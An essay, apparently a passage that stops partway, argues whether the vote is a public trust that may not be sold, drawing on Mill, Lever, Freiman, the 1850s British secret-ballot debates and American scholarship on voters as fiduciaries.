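# The vote as a public trust: why selling it is said to be wrong, and whether people who give feedback to AI hold a similar trust

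## What it means to say that a vote is held in trust

Vote selling means taking money or goods in return for casting one's vote as the buyer directs, or for handing over the ballot. For example, a voter in a county election might accept 50 dollars to vote for a candidate she would not otherwise have picked. Both she and the buyer prefer the trade to no trade. Yet Holzer (2009), in *Political Vote Buying Statutes*, reports that the federal government and all fifty states ban vote buying in primary and general elections, and that the bans cover cigarettes and food vouchers as well as cash. Hasen (2000), in *Vote Buying*, called the bans uncontroversial but the rationales for them "more contestable than may first appear."

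One of those rationales, an old one, is that a voter holds her vote in trust for the public, roughly as a guardian holds a child's money, and so may not sell it. The idea of a trust could help explain whom the 50-dollar sale wrongs, given that both the buyer and the seller are happy with it.

The price is realistic. In *Vote Markets*, the philosopher Christopher Freiman (2014), who wants to legalise vote selling, describes a race for county commissioner in Dodge County, Georgia, in which two candidates bid for absentee ballots. He reports that votes sold for 20 to 40 dollars and that the winner led by 31 votes out of about 11,000.

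If the sale wrongs anyone, it presumably wrongs the other residents. Freiman discusses an example by the economist Greg Mankiw in which Andy, Ben and Carl vote on a project that costs 9 dollars, funded by a tax of 3 dollars on each of them. Andy values the project at 8 dollars and the others value it at nothing, so it would fail. Andy then buys Ben's vote for 4 dollars. Andy and Ben each end up 1 dollar better off, and Carl 3 dollars worse off. But the political philosopher Michael Sandel, himself a critic of vote selling, replied that an objection based on Carl's loss would also apply to persuasion. If Andy had persuaded Ben with a good speech, Carl would have lost the same 3 dollars, and nobody thinks Andy should have kept quiet. So Carl's loss can't be all that is wrong with the sale. If the payment wrongs him and the speech doesn't, he must have some claim on how Ben decides to vote.

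Lippert-Rasmussen (2022), in *Vote markets, democracy and relational egalitarianism*, gives an example that makes that claim easier to feel. Three campers, Seller, Buyer and Upright, cannot leave the wilderness until the end of the summer. They have materials to make either bows and arrows or fishing rods, and they agree to decide by majority vote and enforce the result. Seller and Upright want rods. Buyer wants bows, pays Seller a small sum, and wins two to one. Lippert-Rasmussen's intuition is that Upright has no obligation to accept this decision and that the others would have no right to force it on him. He admits that he has little to say to readers who see nothing wrong with the deal. Most people probably do object, and they feel for Upright, who took no part in the deal and gained nothing from it.

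### Trustees and beneficiaries

A trust is an arrangement in which someone holds a power or property that she must use for others' benefit. Suppose a grandmother leaves 30,000 dollars to a nine-year-old boy and names his aunt to look after the money until he grows up. The aunt is the trustee, the person who holds and uses what is in trust, and the boy is the beneficiary, the person she must act for. The British government's guide *Types of trust* describes the simplest version, the bare trust, as a common way to pass assets to young people. The money is in the trustee's name, and in England and Wales the beneficiary can claim all of it at 18. Until then the aunt signs the forms and chooses the bank, but she may not treat the money as her own.

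A fiduciary duty restrains the trustee. This is the legal duty of someone acting for another to be loyal to that person's interests. Lawyers, company directors and many others owe one too. In *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out*, Galoob and Leib (2018) define a fiduciary as someone with discretion, power or authority over a beneficiary's legal and practical interests, and they put loyalty at the core of what a fiduciary owes.

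Suppose a broker offers the aunt 500 dollars to move the boy's savings into a fund that the broker sells, and she accepts. Both are content, but the deal clearly wrongs the boy. It would wrong him even if the fund did well, because the no-profit rule of trust law forbids a trustee to keep an unauthorised gain from her position, whether or not the beneficiary loses by it. People who think of the vote as a trust believe the 50-dollar sale wrongs the public in the same way.

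The comparison holds even though no official tells a voter whom to choose, because trustees can also have wide discretion. In what the British guide calls a discretionary trust, they may decide how much to pay out, to which beneficiary, how often and on what conditions. A voter also belongs to the public for whom she holds the vote, and trust law allows for that. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 402*, which lists the requirements for creating a trust, the same person may not be both the sole trustee and the sole beneficiary, so a trustee may be one of several beneficiaries. If the grandmother had left the money for the aunt and the boy together, the aunt could properly have gained from it, but she would still have owed the boy her loyalty.

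### Property, personal right or trust

The trust view has two rivals, and people who discuss vote selling often notice only one of them.

| View of the vote | May the voter use it purely for her own ends? | May she sell it? | A comparable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Yes | Yes | A house |
| Personal right | Yes | No | A non-transferable season ticket |
| Trust | No | No | The aunt's control of the boy's money |

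In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that the vote is a trust because it is power over others. He asked on what ground anyone could blame a voter for selling his vote if it belonged to him for his own sake, like his house or his government stock. This argument works only if people may sell whatever they hold for their own sake, and that is not always so. The holder of a non-transferable season ticket may go to the match or stay at home as she pleases, but she may not sell the ticket.

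Sandel makes a similar jump in a passage that Freiman quotes. A citizen called for jury duty may not hire a substitute, and Sandel thinks this is because civic duties are "public responsibilities" and not private property. That may be right about juries, but as a general pattern of reasoning it skips the middle row of the table. Proving that votes are not property rules out one view and leaves two, and on one of those the voter owes the public nothing in particular.

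Some good reasons for banning the sale of a right have nothing to do with trusts. One is to protect other people who hold the same right. If a voter could prove to a buyer how she had voted, an employer could demand the same proof from his staff, so a legislature might forbid sales to keep the ballot secret. Lippert-Rasmussen lists several more reasons from the literature. Critics variously fear that people who sell their votes will ignore most of what a party stands for, that payment spoils what voting expresses about membership of a community, and that voters will lose interest in public affairs. He also describes what he calls the republican objection, that voters have a duty to support the candidate they believe will promote the common good. (The common good is what benefits the members of a political community as a whole, though people dispute what that consists of.) He cites Mill for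 this objection, which is the most similar of these to the trust argument.

Lippert-Rasmussen's own explanation of the camping case fits the personal-right view fairly well. He distinguishes a voter's ranking of the possible group decisions from her ranking of her own possible actions on polling day. Seller ranks rods above bows, but he also ranks "vote for bows and get paid" above "vote for rods and get nothing," and he acts on that second ranking. His vote therefore no longer expresses his opinion on the question before the group, and Upright has to live with a result produced by someone else's private bargain. This explanation doesn't depend on why Seller prefers rods, which could be simply that he likes fish. Lippert-Rasmussen leaves open whether selfish rankings are wrong on other grounds, so a reader can accept his objection to the sale and still think that citizens may vote for whatever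 suits them best.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* (2016) quotes Hasen's description of another idea, that votes "belong to the community as a whole" and individual voters should not be able to part with them. This idea resembles the trust view but gives a different reason why selling a vote is wrong. If the community owns the vote, the seller is selling someone else's property. A trustee may well have legal title to what she holds, as the aunt does, and her wrong lies in what she does with it.

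### Two forms of sale

Freiman distinguishes two things a vote buyer might pay for. In paid performance, which is how the philosopher Jason Brennan understands vote selling, the voter keeps her ballot and marks it as the buyer wishes. In a transfer of the ballot, the buyer acquires the ballot and casts it along with his own. A buyer of performance can't tell whether he got what he paid for unless the voter gives up the secrecy of her ballot, whereas a buyer who holds the ballot doesn't have this problem.

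Freiman denies that either form of vote selling requires anyone to own the vote. For paid performance, he adapts Brennan's comparison to a drug company that pays a man to take an experimental drug. The company pays him to use his body in a certain way but does not come to own it. For the transfer of ballots, he points to surrogacy contracts, which transfer rights over a child whom no one owns. Defenders of vote markets can therefore accept that votes are not property and still defend the markets.

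Their agreement does not help them against the trust view, because that view does not depend on who owns what. The aunt who takes a fee to invest as the broker tells her has sold a performance. If she sold the broker her password and let him run the account, she would have made a transfer. Both are disloyal, even though the account is in her name. The comparisons also look weaker against the trust view. The man in the drug trial has power only over his own body. A surrogacy contract does involve power over another person, but parents are a standard example of people who must use their power for someone else's good; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry groups them with doctors and jurors as fiduciaries. A believer in the trust view can accept the comparison and ask whether the transfer is good for the child.

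### The argument in four steps

The trust argument, set out in full, runs as follows.

1. A vote is power over other people.
2. Whoever has power over other people holds it in trust for them.
3. A trustee may not sell the use of that power for her own gain.
4. So a voter who sells her vote does wrong.

Steps 1 and 2 are close to Mill's own words. He implies step 3 more than he states it, when he challenges those who call the vote a right to explain what would be wrong with selling it. Step 3 needs careful wording, because trustees sell things all the time. If the boy's inheritance included shares, the aunt could sell them for his benefit, and a prudent aunt might have to. But she may not sell her decision. That restriction covers both forms of vote sale, since a voter who takes the 50 dollars is profiting from how someone uses the power, whether she marks the ballot herself or hands it over.

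The word "trust" also has to mean the same thing in steps 2 and 3, and it is not obvious that it does. Mill says that power over others is "morally, in the fullest force of the term, a trust," and he means a moral relation that can hold regardless of the law. Much of step 3's plausibility comes from trust law, where the aunt answers to a court under rules that judges have developed over a long time. A critic could agree that voters ought to have the public in mind but deny that every rule for trustees applies to them. The argument works only if the ban on selling is part of what it means to hold power for others, and not just a precaution that lawyers found useful in managing estates.

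As it stands, step 2 is broader than most people's convictions, because it seems to cover company shares. A majority of shareholders binds the minority, which looks like power over others. Yet Lippert-Rasmussen cites work that treats buying votes from stockholders as legitimate, if controversial, and he thinks the practice need not be wrong. He points out that anyone who wants a larger say in a company can buy more stock, and that shareholders invest to make money, while citizens are supposed to have an equal say. A defender of the trust argument could use those differences to limit step 2 to political power, which is backed by force and which nobody can escape by selling a stake. The defender could instead accept that shareholders are trustees too.

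The trust argument does not depend on the common worry that the rich would buy up political power. That worry is about who would end up with the votes, and it is much weaker if incomes are equal or the state caps how much each person may spend on votes. Under the trust argument, a rich woman who sells her vote to a poor neighbour for 50 dollars still does wrong.

The conclusion in step 4 is a moral one, and it does not yet establish what the law should be. A legal right to vote requires the state to let a citizen vote and to count that vote. As the Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out, a person can have the right to vote for a certain candidate even if they should not do it. Freiman relies on this distinction. He allows that a duty to serve the common good may be a sound moral limit on how people vote, but he denies that it is a sound basis for law, partly because the law permits selfish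 voting.

Lippert-Rasmussen also suggests that a poor person who sells her vote to buy food may do nothing wrong, and that legalising the trade could still be wrong. He denies that an act's wrongness is in itself a reason to forbid it, but he counts it in favour of a ban that fewer people would then commit the wrong. Step 4 therefore justifies a ban only with a further premise about what the ban would achieve and how much intrusion it would need. A person can accept all four steps and oppose the ban, or reject step 2 and support the ban to protect the secret ballot.

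## Mill's argument that power over others is a trust

John Stuart Mill, the Victorian philosopher, made the trust argument during a dispute about secret voting. When he published *Considerations on Representative Government* in 1861, British electors still voted in public. Reformers wanted the secret ballot, and Mill argued against it in chapter X. He feared that a man who voted in secret would conclude that he had the vote for his own benefit and could give it however he liked. He brought up the sale of votes to show where that idea leads.

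### From power to trust

Mill argues that nobody can have a moral right to power over other people, although the law may grant a legal one. If society lets someone hold such power, he holds it as a trust. Electors and members of Parliament both exercise power over others when they vote. An elector therefore holds his vote as a trust and must cast it according to his "best and most conscientious opinion of the public good."

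Mill denies that anyone has a right to power over others, including the vote, but he also writes that the suffrage is due to a citizen, partly so that he can protect himself. The political philosopher Annabelle Lever (2007), in *Mill and the Secret Ballot*, points out that in an earlier chapter Mill called it a personal injustice to deny someone a say, unless this prevents some greater evil. So he must be using "right" narrowly, to mean something that belongs to a person "for his own sake," to use as he likes. A citizen can have a strong claim to receive a vote without having any claim to use it that way. Similarly, a mother has a strong claim against the neighbours to bring up her own child, but she doesn't have that power for her own enjoyment.

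Mill's remarks on club elections help explain what he means by power. When club members vote on whether to admit someone, Mill says, each may vote as he pleases, because he is only declaring whether he wants to associate with that person. Secrecy does no harm there and prevents quarrels. Rejection may hurt the candidate badly, but he had no claim to the members' company, and they don't tell him how to live afterward. By contrast, the winners of a parliamentary election make laws for everyone, including people who voted against them. If any effect on another person counted as power over him, the club vote would be a trust too, so Mill needs to mean the power to impose decisions that other people must live under.

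Mill says nobody expects the owner of a house or of government stock to consider the public benefit "exclusively" when he uses it. A house owner may owe his neighbours a safe chimney, but otherwise he can do as he likes with the house. Mill thinks a voter has no such freedom, and that his personal wishes have no more to do with his vote than a juror's have to do with the verdict.

The comparison with jurors fits vote selling well. A juror may not take 50 dollars for her verdict, even if the buyer wants the verdict that the evidence supports. The comparison fits voting in general less well. A juror's wishes are no evidence of what happened, but a voter is partly deciding what would be good for a group she belongs to, and what people want is some evidence of what would be good for them. If most residents of a town want a library, that is a reason to build one. A trustee may ask the beneficiaries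 what they want, and a voter who is one of the beneficiaries can count her own answer with the rest. So Mill could call the vote a trust without excluding personal wishes as completely as he does.

### The voter's excuses

Mill asks people who call the vote a right how they could blame a voter for selling it, or for using it to please someone whose favour he wants. A shopkeeper who votes to please his best customer takes no money, but he too has put the vote to private use.

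Mill's contemporaries knew this problem. Hansard's *The Ballot*, the record of an 1854 House of Commons debate, includes a speech by Sir William Molesworth, a cabinet minister who supported secret voting. Molesworth imagined how a poor man might defend taking a bribe. The man says that the shopkeeper votes against his conscience to keep his customers, the tenant votes to get his rent lowered, and the great landowner who controls a county's votes hopes for a peerage. He asks why a poor man alone should refuse a few pounds that would help his wife and children. Molesworth thought these arguments fallacious but admitted that they were hard to refute. They are easier to refute on the trust view, because the shopkeeper, the tenant and the landowner are also misusing a trust. The comparison shows that the poor man is no worse than they are, but it doesn't justify selling his vote.

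Another excuse is that one vote makes no difference. Mill answers with what can be called the sole-voter rule, that a voter should vote exactly as he ought to if he were the only voter. Suppose one woman alone chose the member of Parliament for a town. She would plainly be exercising power over her neighbours, and few people would think it right for her to sell the seat. Mill claims that she has the same duty when thousands of others also vote.

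Mill's rule that people should vote as if they were the sole voter is attractive as a rule about motives, but it is poor advice about tactics. A sole voter would pick the best candidate, but a real voter may know that this candidate has no chance and that the second best could beat the worst with a little help. If she cares about the public good, she has a reason to vote for the second best. Mill's rule is better understood as requiring her to care about the public good as much as a sole voter should, while still taking account of what other people will do.

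### Whether one vote is power

Under the rule, voters must imagine a power they don't have. Lever thinks this draws attention to a weakness in the argument, since most votes have so little effect that people reasonably wonder why anyone bothers to vote. She adds that her fellow citizens can use their voting power only at elections and only to accept or reject a candidate, and that its effect depends on how everyone else votes.

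Some arithmetic supports her. Suppose 10,000 other people vote in a race between two candidates, and each is equally likely to choose either one. The chance that they tie, so that one more vote decides the result, is about 0.8 percent. With a million other voters, it is about 0.08 percent. If each of those million has a 51 percent chance of choosing the same candidate, the chance of a tie is practically zero. The winner of the Dodge County race led by 31 votes, so no single sale changed the result.

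People can hold a trust together, even when none of them could change the outcome alone. Suppose a charity's nine trustees vote unanimously to sell a building, and one of them took a bribe for his vote. He has betrayed the charity, even though it would have sold the building anyway. The same is true of members of Parliament. The Commons rejected the secret ballot by 194 votes to 157 in 1854 and, according to Hansard, by 218 to 166 the next year. No member could have changed either result alone, but nobody would conclude that the members were free to sell their votes.

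Mill's premise should therefore say that a vote is a share in power over others. This version is true, but it supports a milder judgment of the individual voter. Someone with a tiny share of power can usually do only a tiny amount of harm, and Lever is right that this limits what the state may do to prevent it. It probably also limits how much blame a voter deserves for selling her vote. But we can't tell from the size of her share whether she holds it for herself or for the public.

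### A trust or a duty not to harm

A harder problem for Mill is that many people have power over others without being trustees. A lorry driver could kill the pedestrians she passes, so she must drive carefully, but she may still drive to the beach purely for fun. Perhaps voters are likewise free to please themselves as long as they don't help bring about injustice. The 50-dollar sale would then be wrong only if the buyer's candidate would treat people unjustly, and a voter who sold her vote to the better candidate would have done nothing wrong.

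Mill's best reply is that the driver has power over others only as a side effect of going where she wants to go. A vote has no such private use, because anyone who casts one is helping to decide what other people must do. This difference is real, but it doesn't show for whose benefit the voter should decide. For that, Mill needs a further premise about why citizens have votes. Lord Palmerston, then prime minister, stated one in the debate of 1855. According to Hansard, he said that the law had entrusted the vote to some people for the good of everyone, and not for their own. If that is why people have votes, a voter who uses hers just for herself is misusing it.

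Mill accepts that the vote is a means of self-protection, but he adds that a voter may protect himself only against treatment from which he must also protect every fellow citizen. Lever objects that he gives no argument for this limit. If one person may defend herself, so may everyone else, but it doesn't follow that she has to defend them. Some people also face threats that others can't face. And a person who is unwilling to help others may deserve criticism without losing the right to protect herself.

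This objection seems largely correct. A defender of Mill can still say that a vote differs from a locked door, which protects its owner and burdens nobody else. A citizen who votes to cut her own taxes is usually voting for someone else to pay more or receive less, so she should ask whether that is fair to them. She therefore owes fairness to everyone the result will bind. This duty is stronger than the driver's duty of care, but weaker than the exclusive concern for the public that Mill demands.

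### Lever's case for calling the vote a right

Lever's main criticism is that Mill blurs the difference between voters and the people they elect. Mill wrote that the more freely an elector votes, the more his position resembles that of a member of Parliament, and that publicity is then "indispensable." Lever replies that legislators make binding decisions on other people's behalf. They have salaries, information and offices that voters lack, and they can organise easily because there are few of them. They also answer to the voters. She says it therefore makes sense to call legislators trustees and make them vote in public, but it is peculiar to say the same of the people who chose them.

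The Spectator, a weekly magazine, had already made a similar point during the dispute. Its May 1855 article *The Elective Franchise "A Trust"* denied that electors were anyone's delegates. Constituents can judge a member of Parliament on his individual acts and refuse to re-elect him, but nobody can punish an elector who votes for a "landed buffoon." The article concluded that when electors as a body choose badly, the only remedy is to change who has the vote.

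A defender of Mill can accept all these differences. An aunt who looks after 30,000 dollars and a manager who runs a pension fund are both trustees, but the manager should publish far more about what he does. In the same way, voters and legislators could both hold trusts but have to account for their votes in very different ways. This reply saves the claim that the vote is a trust, but Mill can no longer argue that voters must vote openly because legislators do.

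Lever also asks for whom voters are supposed to be trustees. People normally hold trusts for those who can't act for themselves, she says, so it seems perverse to be a trustee for other voters. Mill doesn't answer this clearly in his chapter, but in an 1859 letter, quoted in Buchstein's *Public Voting and Political Modernization* (2010), he wrote that each participant in government should feel himself "a trustee for all his fellow citizens and for posterity." That includes people who can't vote, such as children and future generations, and in 1859 it also included women and most working men. Lever's generalisation about trusts is also too strong, because pension trustees manage funds for members who are mostly capable adults.

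Her remaining objection is that calling the vote a trust makes not voting seem normal, as if each voter held a special office and had to justify it. In a democracy, every adult citizen is entitled to vote without special justification. She contrasts this with jury service. People have no right to sit on a jury, only a right not to be unfairly excluded, and a legal system could be just without juries. But almost anyone may become a parent, and nobody infers that parents may do as they like. This example suggests that a power can be ordinary and still come with duties to other people.

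Lever prefers to call the vote a right limited by duties to others, which is how she answers Mill's challenge about selling. People have a right to speak freely, but no one thinks this entitles them to incite a crime. Most important rights are bundles of separate permissions and protections, so a right to vote, like the non-transferable season ticket, need not include permission to sell. Henry Berkeley, the member of Parliament who proposed the 1854 motion for the ballot, had given much the same answer in the Commons, as Hansard records. He said the franchise was "a right, not a trust," but a limited right, and one of its limits was that nobody might purchase it.

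But Mill asked on what ground we could blame the seller, and saying that some rights have limits doesn't answer that question. Lever's example of a right that people can't give up is the right against torture, which protects an extremely strong interest of the holder's. A voter who sells one vote for 50 dollars may lose very little, and Lever thinks the voter should be free to give it up for nothing. The reason against selling presumably has to do with other people. Lever accepts that voters probably have duties to others, including duties to promote the public good, which brings her view fairly close to Mill's.

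They still disagree about whether a voter may put anything above the public good of her own country. Lever describes a voter who thinks it morally urgent to stop a massacre abroad. If all the candidates would protect the national interest adequately, she may choose the one most likely to stop the killing, even if another would be slightly better for the country. She may also follow her personal duties when the candidates are about equally good for the public. Lever doubts that voters can be expected to agree on one conception of the public good, because informed and decent people disagree about what it is. A defender of Mill could count the victims of the massacre among the people for whose good the voter must act. Palmerston's version of the trust is for the benefit of "the community at large," which would less easily include them. Under either version, she may not choose a candidate because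 someone paid her to.

### The quarrel over the ballot

Mill supported the secret ballot before he opposed it. His father, James Mill, published an influential plea for the ballot in 1830. He argued that British voters depended on the aristocracy and could vote independently only in secret, while Americans had little need for secrecy because few of them depended on anyone. Buchstein reports that the younger Mill worked for the ballot in the 1830s but had turned against it by 1853, when he called it a step backward. Mill said that Harriet Taylor, his companion and later his wife, had changed her mind before he did. He finished an essay on the ballot in January 1854, published it in 1859, and copied much of it into chapter X.

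By then politicians on both sides of the ballot debate were calling the vote a trust, so holding that view did not commit anyone to open voting. Palmerston argued in 1855 that anyone who holds a public trust should carry it out in front of the whole country. According to a report in Dickens Journals Online, an opponent of the ballot, probably Palmerston, said in the 1854 debate that the franchise would be a trust even if everyone could vote. Mill complains in his chapter that the radical John Bright and his "school of democrats" insisted on calling the franchise a right. Yet according to Hansard, Bright told the Commons in 1854 that it had given the voter a trust and refused him the means to fulfil it. Another member, a Mr Phinn, called the franchise a trust in the way that wealth and intellect are trusts, for which people answer only to their Maker. Mill acknowledges that the ballot's earlier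 promoters had not thought of the vote as the voter's own.

The strongest argument for open voting was that most people could not vote. The Chartists, a working-class movement that demanded the vote for all men, objected to secrecy while only a minority had the franchise, because voters would then decide for everyone else without letting the others see what they had done. In an 1852 report on Dickens Journals Online, the Conservative Benjamin Disraeli, a future prime minister, makes the same objection, saying he can conceive of no more cunning device for an oligarchy than a small electorate voting in secret. Mill called the Chartists' argument "unassailable" and extended it to women. If Parliament were considering whether married women could own property, or whether men who beat their wives should face heavier penalties, he argued, a man's wife and daughters would be entitled to know whether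 he voted for a candidate who would support such laws.

Molesworth thought this reasoning defeated itself. He argued that if people without votes are fit to judge how an elector votes, they are fit to vote and should be allowed to, and if they are unfit, the elector needs protection from them. Mill had once found this argument conclusive but now rejected it. He replied that influencing a voter is a smaller power than voting, and that people may be ready for it sooner. That is hard to accept today as a reason to keep anyone from voting. Mill also argued, more convincingly, that people who have to defend a decision think harder about it, even if their critics are poor judges.

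### What open voting tells the public and the buyer

Mill argued that voting should be open because the vote is a trust. If the public is entitled to a man's vote, he asked, isn't it also entitled to know how he voted? Voters are answerable to the public, just as an aunt who holds a boy's money should show him what she has done with it. Mill also thought that publicity would improve how people vote. Many voters have some preferences on private grounds and others on public grounds, and would be embarrassed to admit the private ones. If they expect questions, they will decide beforehand how they could defend their vote.

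Mill thought secret voting was sometimes justified. When voters depend heavily on powerful people, secrecy "may be the smaller evil," and he thought the late Roman republic had needed it. He believed that landlords and employers in England were losing their power to coerce voters, and that the voter's own selfishness was now the greater danger. He even treated the growth of bribery as a sign of progress, because a voter who has to be bribed is no longer voting on his landlord's orders.

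But open voting makes bribery easier. As Molesworth explained, a candidate who pays for votes can see whether he got them. In a close race he could also follow the running totals and buy the last dozen votes late in the day. Under secret voting, the only bribe worth offering would be a promise to pay a large group if the candidate won. Molesworth gave the example of a candidate who is sure of 300 votes in a town with 1,000 voters. To be certain of winning, he would have to promise money to 201 more. That many people could not keep the secret, and afterwards others would demand payment too, since he could not prove that they had voted against him. Opponents of the secret ballot answered that it would hide corruption. According to Hansard, one of them said in the 1855 debate that it would let bribery go on forever "without the possibility of detection."

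Mill doesn't really answer Molesworth in his chapter. He mentions that the ballot was useful in ancient Athens, where someone might have bribed the voters, but he doesn't apply the lesson to English elections. His view that coercion was fading rested on his general impression of the country, and there was evidence against it. Molesworth told the Commons that nearly all his tenants had voted for the candidate he favoured, even though he had put no pressure on them and had been told they would all vote the other way. In the 1855 debate, a member read out a landlord's letter telling a tenant to vote as instructed or leave his farm.

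George Grote, who led the campaign for the ballot in the 1830s, had found a deeper problem with Mill's inference. Hansard records Berkeley quoting him at length. Grote said an elector's duty is to give his own opinion sincerely, so two neighbours can both do their duty although one votes Tory and the other Radical. Publicity shows how each man voted but not whether he was sincere. A trustee's accounts are useful because they can reveal that she spent the money on herself. The public can learn much less from the record of an open election about whether a voter did his duty, but a buyer can use it to check that the man he paid voted as agreed.

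Onlookers may also decide what counts as a breach of trust. Berkeley pointed out that a Tory without a vote would consider any vote for a Whig a breach, and vice versa. He described an election in Cork at which non-electors chalked the backs of men who voted for the Conservative candidate and later stoned them nearly to death. Henry Romilly, a contemporary critic, worried in 1865 that voters who answer to public opinion would simply vote for the most popular candidate. In Buchstein's account, Mill replied by distinguishing "brute force" from the pressure of opinion, which he thought would make voters more careful to follow their sincere views. Lever is unconvinced, and argues that compulsory openness would favour confident and thick-skinned people, while timid people might stay at home.

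Mill's own comparison with jurors also counts against open voting. Jurors have power over the defendant that they must not use for themselves, yet they usually deliberate in private, which protects them from threats and bribes. Bright's use of the word "trust" fits this case better than Mill's does, because people may have good reason to protect someone who must decide on their behalf from pressure, even if that means not knowing what he decided.

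Parliament eventually agreed that voters needed this protection. Some still objected. In 1871, according to Hansard, a member told the Commons that the day the secret ballot arrived would be one of "bitter humiliation" for the nation, because it would show that the British could not let electors vote openly. In May 1872 Mill wrote to a friend that, to his "great regret", the country was about to try it. The Ballot Act received royal assent on 18 July 1872, and voters in the Yorkshire town of Pontefract first used the new system on 15 August. In Ireland tenants could now vote against their landlords more safely, and by 1880 the landlords had lost much of their hold on elections. Officials kept a numbered record that could in principle link a voter to his ballot paper, but neither a buyer nor a neighbour could ordinarily check how he had voted.

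## Whether voters are trustees in the legal sense

Mill used the word "trust" for a moral relation. Since 2013, several American law professors have asked whether voters are also trustees in the legal sense, or at least fiduciaries. If they are, they may owe the public the same loyalty that a trustee owes a beneficiary.

### People who cannot vote

Edward Foley, who directed the election law programme at Ohio State University, argued in "Voters as Fiduciaries" (2015) that voters are fiduciaries in every election. Theodore Rave (2016), in *Fiduciary Voters?*, quotes his claim that they "represent, not themselves, but the totality of residents in their community." Foley's argument starts from the fact that laws bind people who can't vote, including children, some adults who are too ill or disabled, and future citizens who don't exist yet. He concludes that voters hold their power on behalf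 of these people too, so a voter who uses it only for herself is like a trustee who spends the trust's assets on herself.

*A Fiduciary Conception of Democracy*, a short essay from Ohio State University that makes the same case, answers the objection that children will get their turn to vote. It argues that this will be too late for future generations, because earlier voters will have used up irreplaceable oil and minerals. The political theorist Dennis Thompson adds examples that take effect sooner, such as laws that spend disproportionately on health care for the elderly and pay for social security out of current taxes.

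Foley also suggests how a voter could decide for so many people. According to Campaign Legal Center's *Getting On The Wall*, a review of his essay, he borrows the "veil of ignorance" from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked people to choose principles of justice without knowing who they would be. The voter should imagine that she acts for a single client whose identity she doesn't know. The client might be a retired banker or a child born in 2060, so the voter can't safely sacrifice anyone's interests. A voter who takes 50 dollars to vote as the buyer directs fails this test, because the client gets neither the money nor her judgment.

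Counting people who cannot vote, such as children, as the beneficiaries partly answers Lever, who thought it perverse to be a trustee for other voters when they can act for themselves. But if only people who cannot vote are beneficiaries, the trust covers too little. Suppose two candidates for county commissioner differ only on how to divide a tax between homeowners and shopkeepers. A homeowner who loses because another voter sold her vote has more at stake than most children do, yet on this view the sale wrongs the children and not him. The trust can explain his complaint only if its beneficiaries include voters.

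Foley does include them, but Rave complains that he is vague about who else belongs. Sometimes the beneficiaries are the residents of a community, and sometimes they are the whole of society, "present and future." The difference matters in disputes such as *Evenwel v. Abbott* (2016), where the Supreme Court had to decide whether states may draw electoral districts with equal total populations or must equalise the number of eligible voters. According to the Campaign Legal Center review, Foley thinks the case is easy because each member of the public deserves equal treatment, whether or not she can vote. (The Court unanimously allowed states to use total population, without relying on his theory.) Rave replies that if voters act for the whole of society, they owe nothing special to their own districts, so it would make more sense to equalise the number of voters and give every trustee the same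 say.

The Ohio State essay limits the beneficiaries to present and future citizens and says they need not include foreigners or animals. This limit doesn't fit the essay's reason for including children, which is that the laws govern them and they have no vote. Both things are also true of most foreigners who live in the country. Mill's distinction between affecting people and making decisions they must live under would give a better boundary. It would include foreign residents and leave out most people abroad, although voters might still have a duty not to harm those left out.

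Children could also have more specific trustees than the whole electorate. Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025) defend a system in which parents represent their children at the polls. They contrast it with Nicholas Stephanopoulos's proposal to give young adults' votes extra weight according to how many unrepresented children live nearby. In an average district, each vote by someone aged 18 to 29 would count as 1.7 votes. Joseph Fishkin would instead lower the voting age to 14. If parents did cast votes for their children, a mother who sold her son's vote would be in almost the same position as the aunt, and few people would defend her. It is harder to say whether she would do the same kind of wrong by selling her own vote.

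### Voters who make law directly

Michael Serota and Ethan Leib had made a narrower claim in "The Political Morality of Voting in Direct Democracy" (2013), which covers only ballot initiatives, where citizens vote directly on a proposed law. As Rave reports their argument, such a vote produces law that coerces other citizens, so anyone who casts one acts as a representative. She must pursue the interests of the people she represents, refuse to "self-deal," and follow an honest and credible idea of the public interest. Serota and Leib call this a moral duty, not one for courts to enforce. They say voters represent the people who don't vote, whether because of youth, illness, laziness or a criminal conviction. More importantly, they say, the winners must represent the losers.

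On this view, Ben in Mankiw's example is a representative, because he votes directly on whether to tax Carl for the project. The people in Dodge County who sold their absentee ballots were only choosing a commissioner, who would make the decisions and owe the duty. This distinction probably does not make much moral difference. If the aunt hired a manager to invest the boy's money, she would still have to choose one for the boy's sake and could not take a fee from an applicant.

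Robert Wechsler, a retired research director at the organisation City Ethics, argues more simply for a similar duty in *A Voter's Obligation to the Public Interest*, a comment on a draft of Foley's essay. He points out that elected representatives have a fiduciary duty to the public, and infers that voters should choose whoever will carry it out best. He considers Foley's further claim, that voters are fiduciaries themselves, valuable but unnecessary. That may be right for voting in general, but the further claim matters for vote selling. A duty to choose the best candidate forbids a voter to take 50 dollars to choose a worse one, but it doesn't obviously forbid her to take 50 dollars to choose the one she already thinks best. The no-profit rule would forbid that, but only if she is a trustee or something like one.

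### Rave's objection that voters are principals

The Supreme Court came close to this question in *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013). California's voters had passed an initiative banning same-sex marriage, and state officials decided not to defend it on appeal. The Court held that the initiative's sponsors had no standing to defend it instead. As Rave reports, it reasoned that they were "plainly not agents of the State" and owed Californians no "fiduciary obligation." He takes this to suggest that voters owe each other nothing. But the case was about who may represent a state in court, and someone without that authority might still owe his fellow citizens something when he votes. Rave himself thinks the Court moved too fast, because it relied on the legal definition of an agent and many fiduciaries are not agents. The aunt, for example, doesn't take instructions from her nephew.

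Still, Rave agrees with the Court that voters are not fiduciaries in the classic sense. Fiduciary duties are meant to align an agent's interests with those of the principal, the person for whom the agent acts. A homeowner's estate agent, for example, may prefer a quick sale to a good one. Rave says there is no such conflict in a ballot initiative, because the voters are all principals deciding for themselves. He adds that if voters are not fiduciaries there, they certainly aren't when they merely elect someone else to decide.

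Rave also doubts that winners can represent losers. On a yes-or-no question their interests are opposed, and the votes that are supposed to represent the losers are cast against them. Class actions raise the same problem, since one plaintiff's settlement may bind people who want something different. Courts handle it by defining the class so that its members' interests match, which nobody can do with a whole population. Rave thinks the claim that voters represent people who don't vote is uncomfortably close to the old doctrine of virtual representation, under which propertied white men supposedly acted for women, slaves and tenants. Fiduciary law also normally keeps a fiduciary out of decisions in which she has a personal stake, but voters have a stake in nearly everything they vote on.

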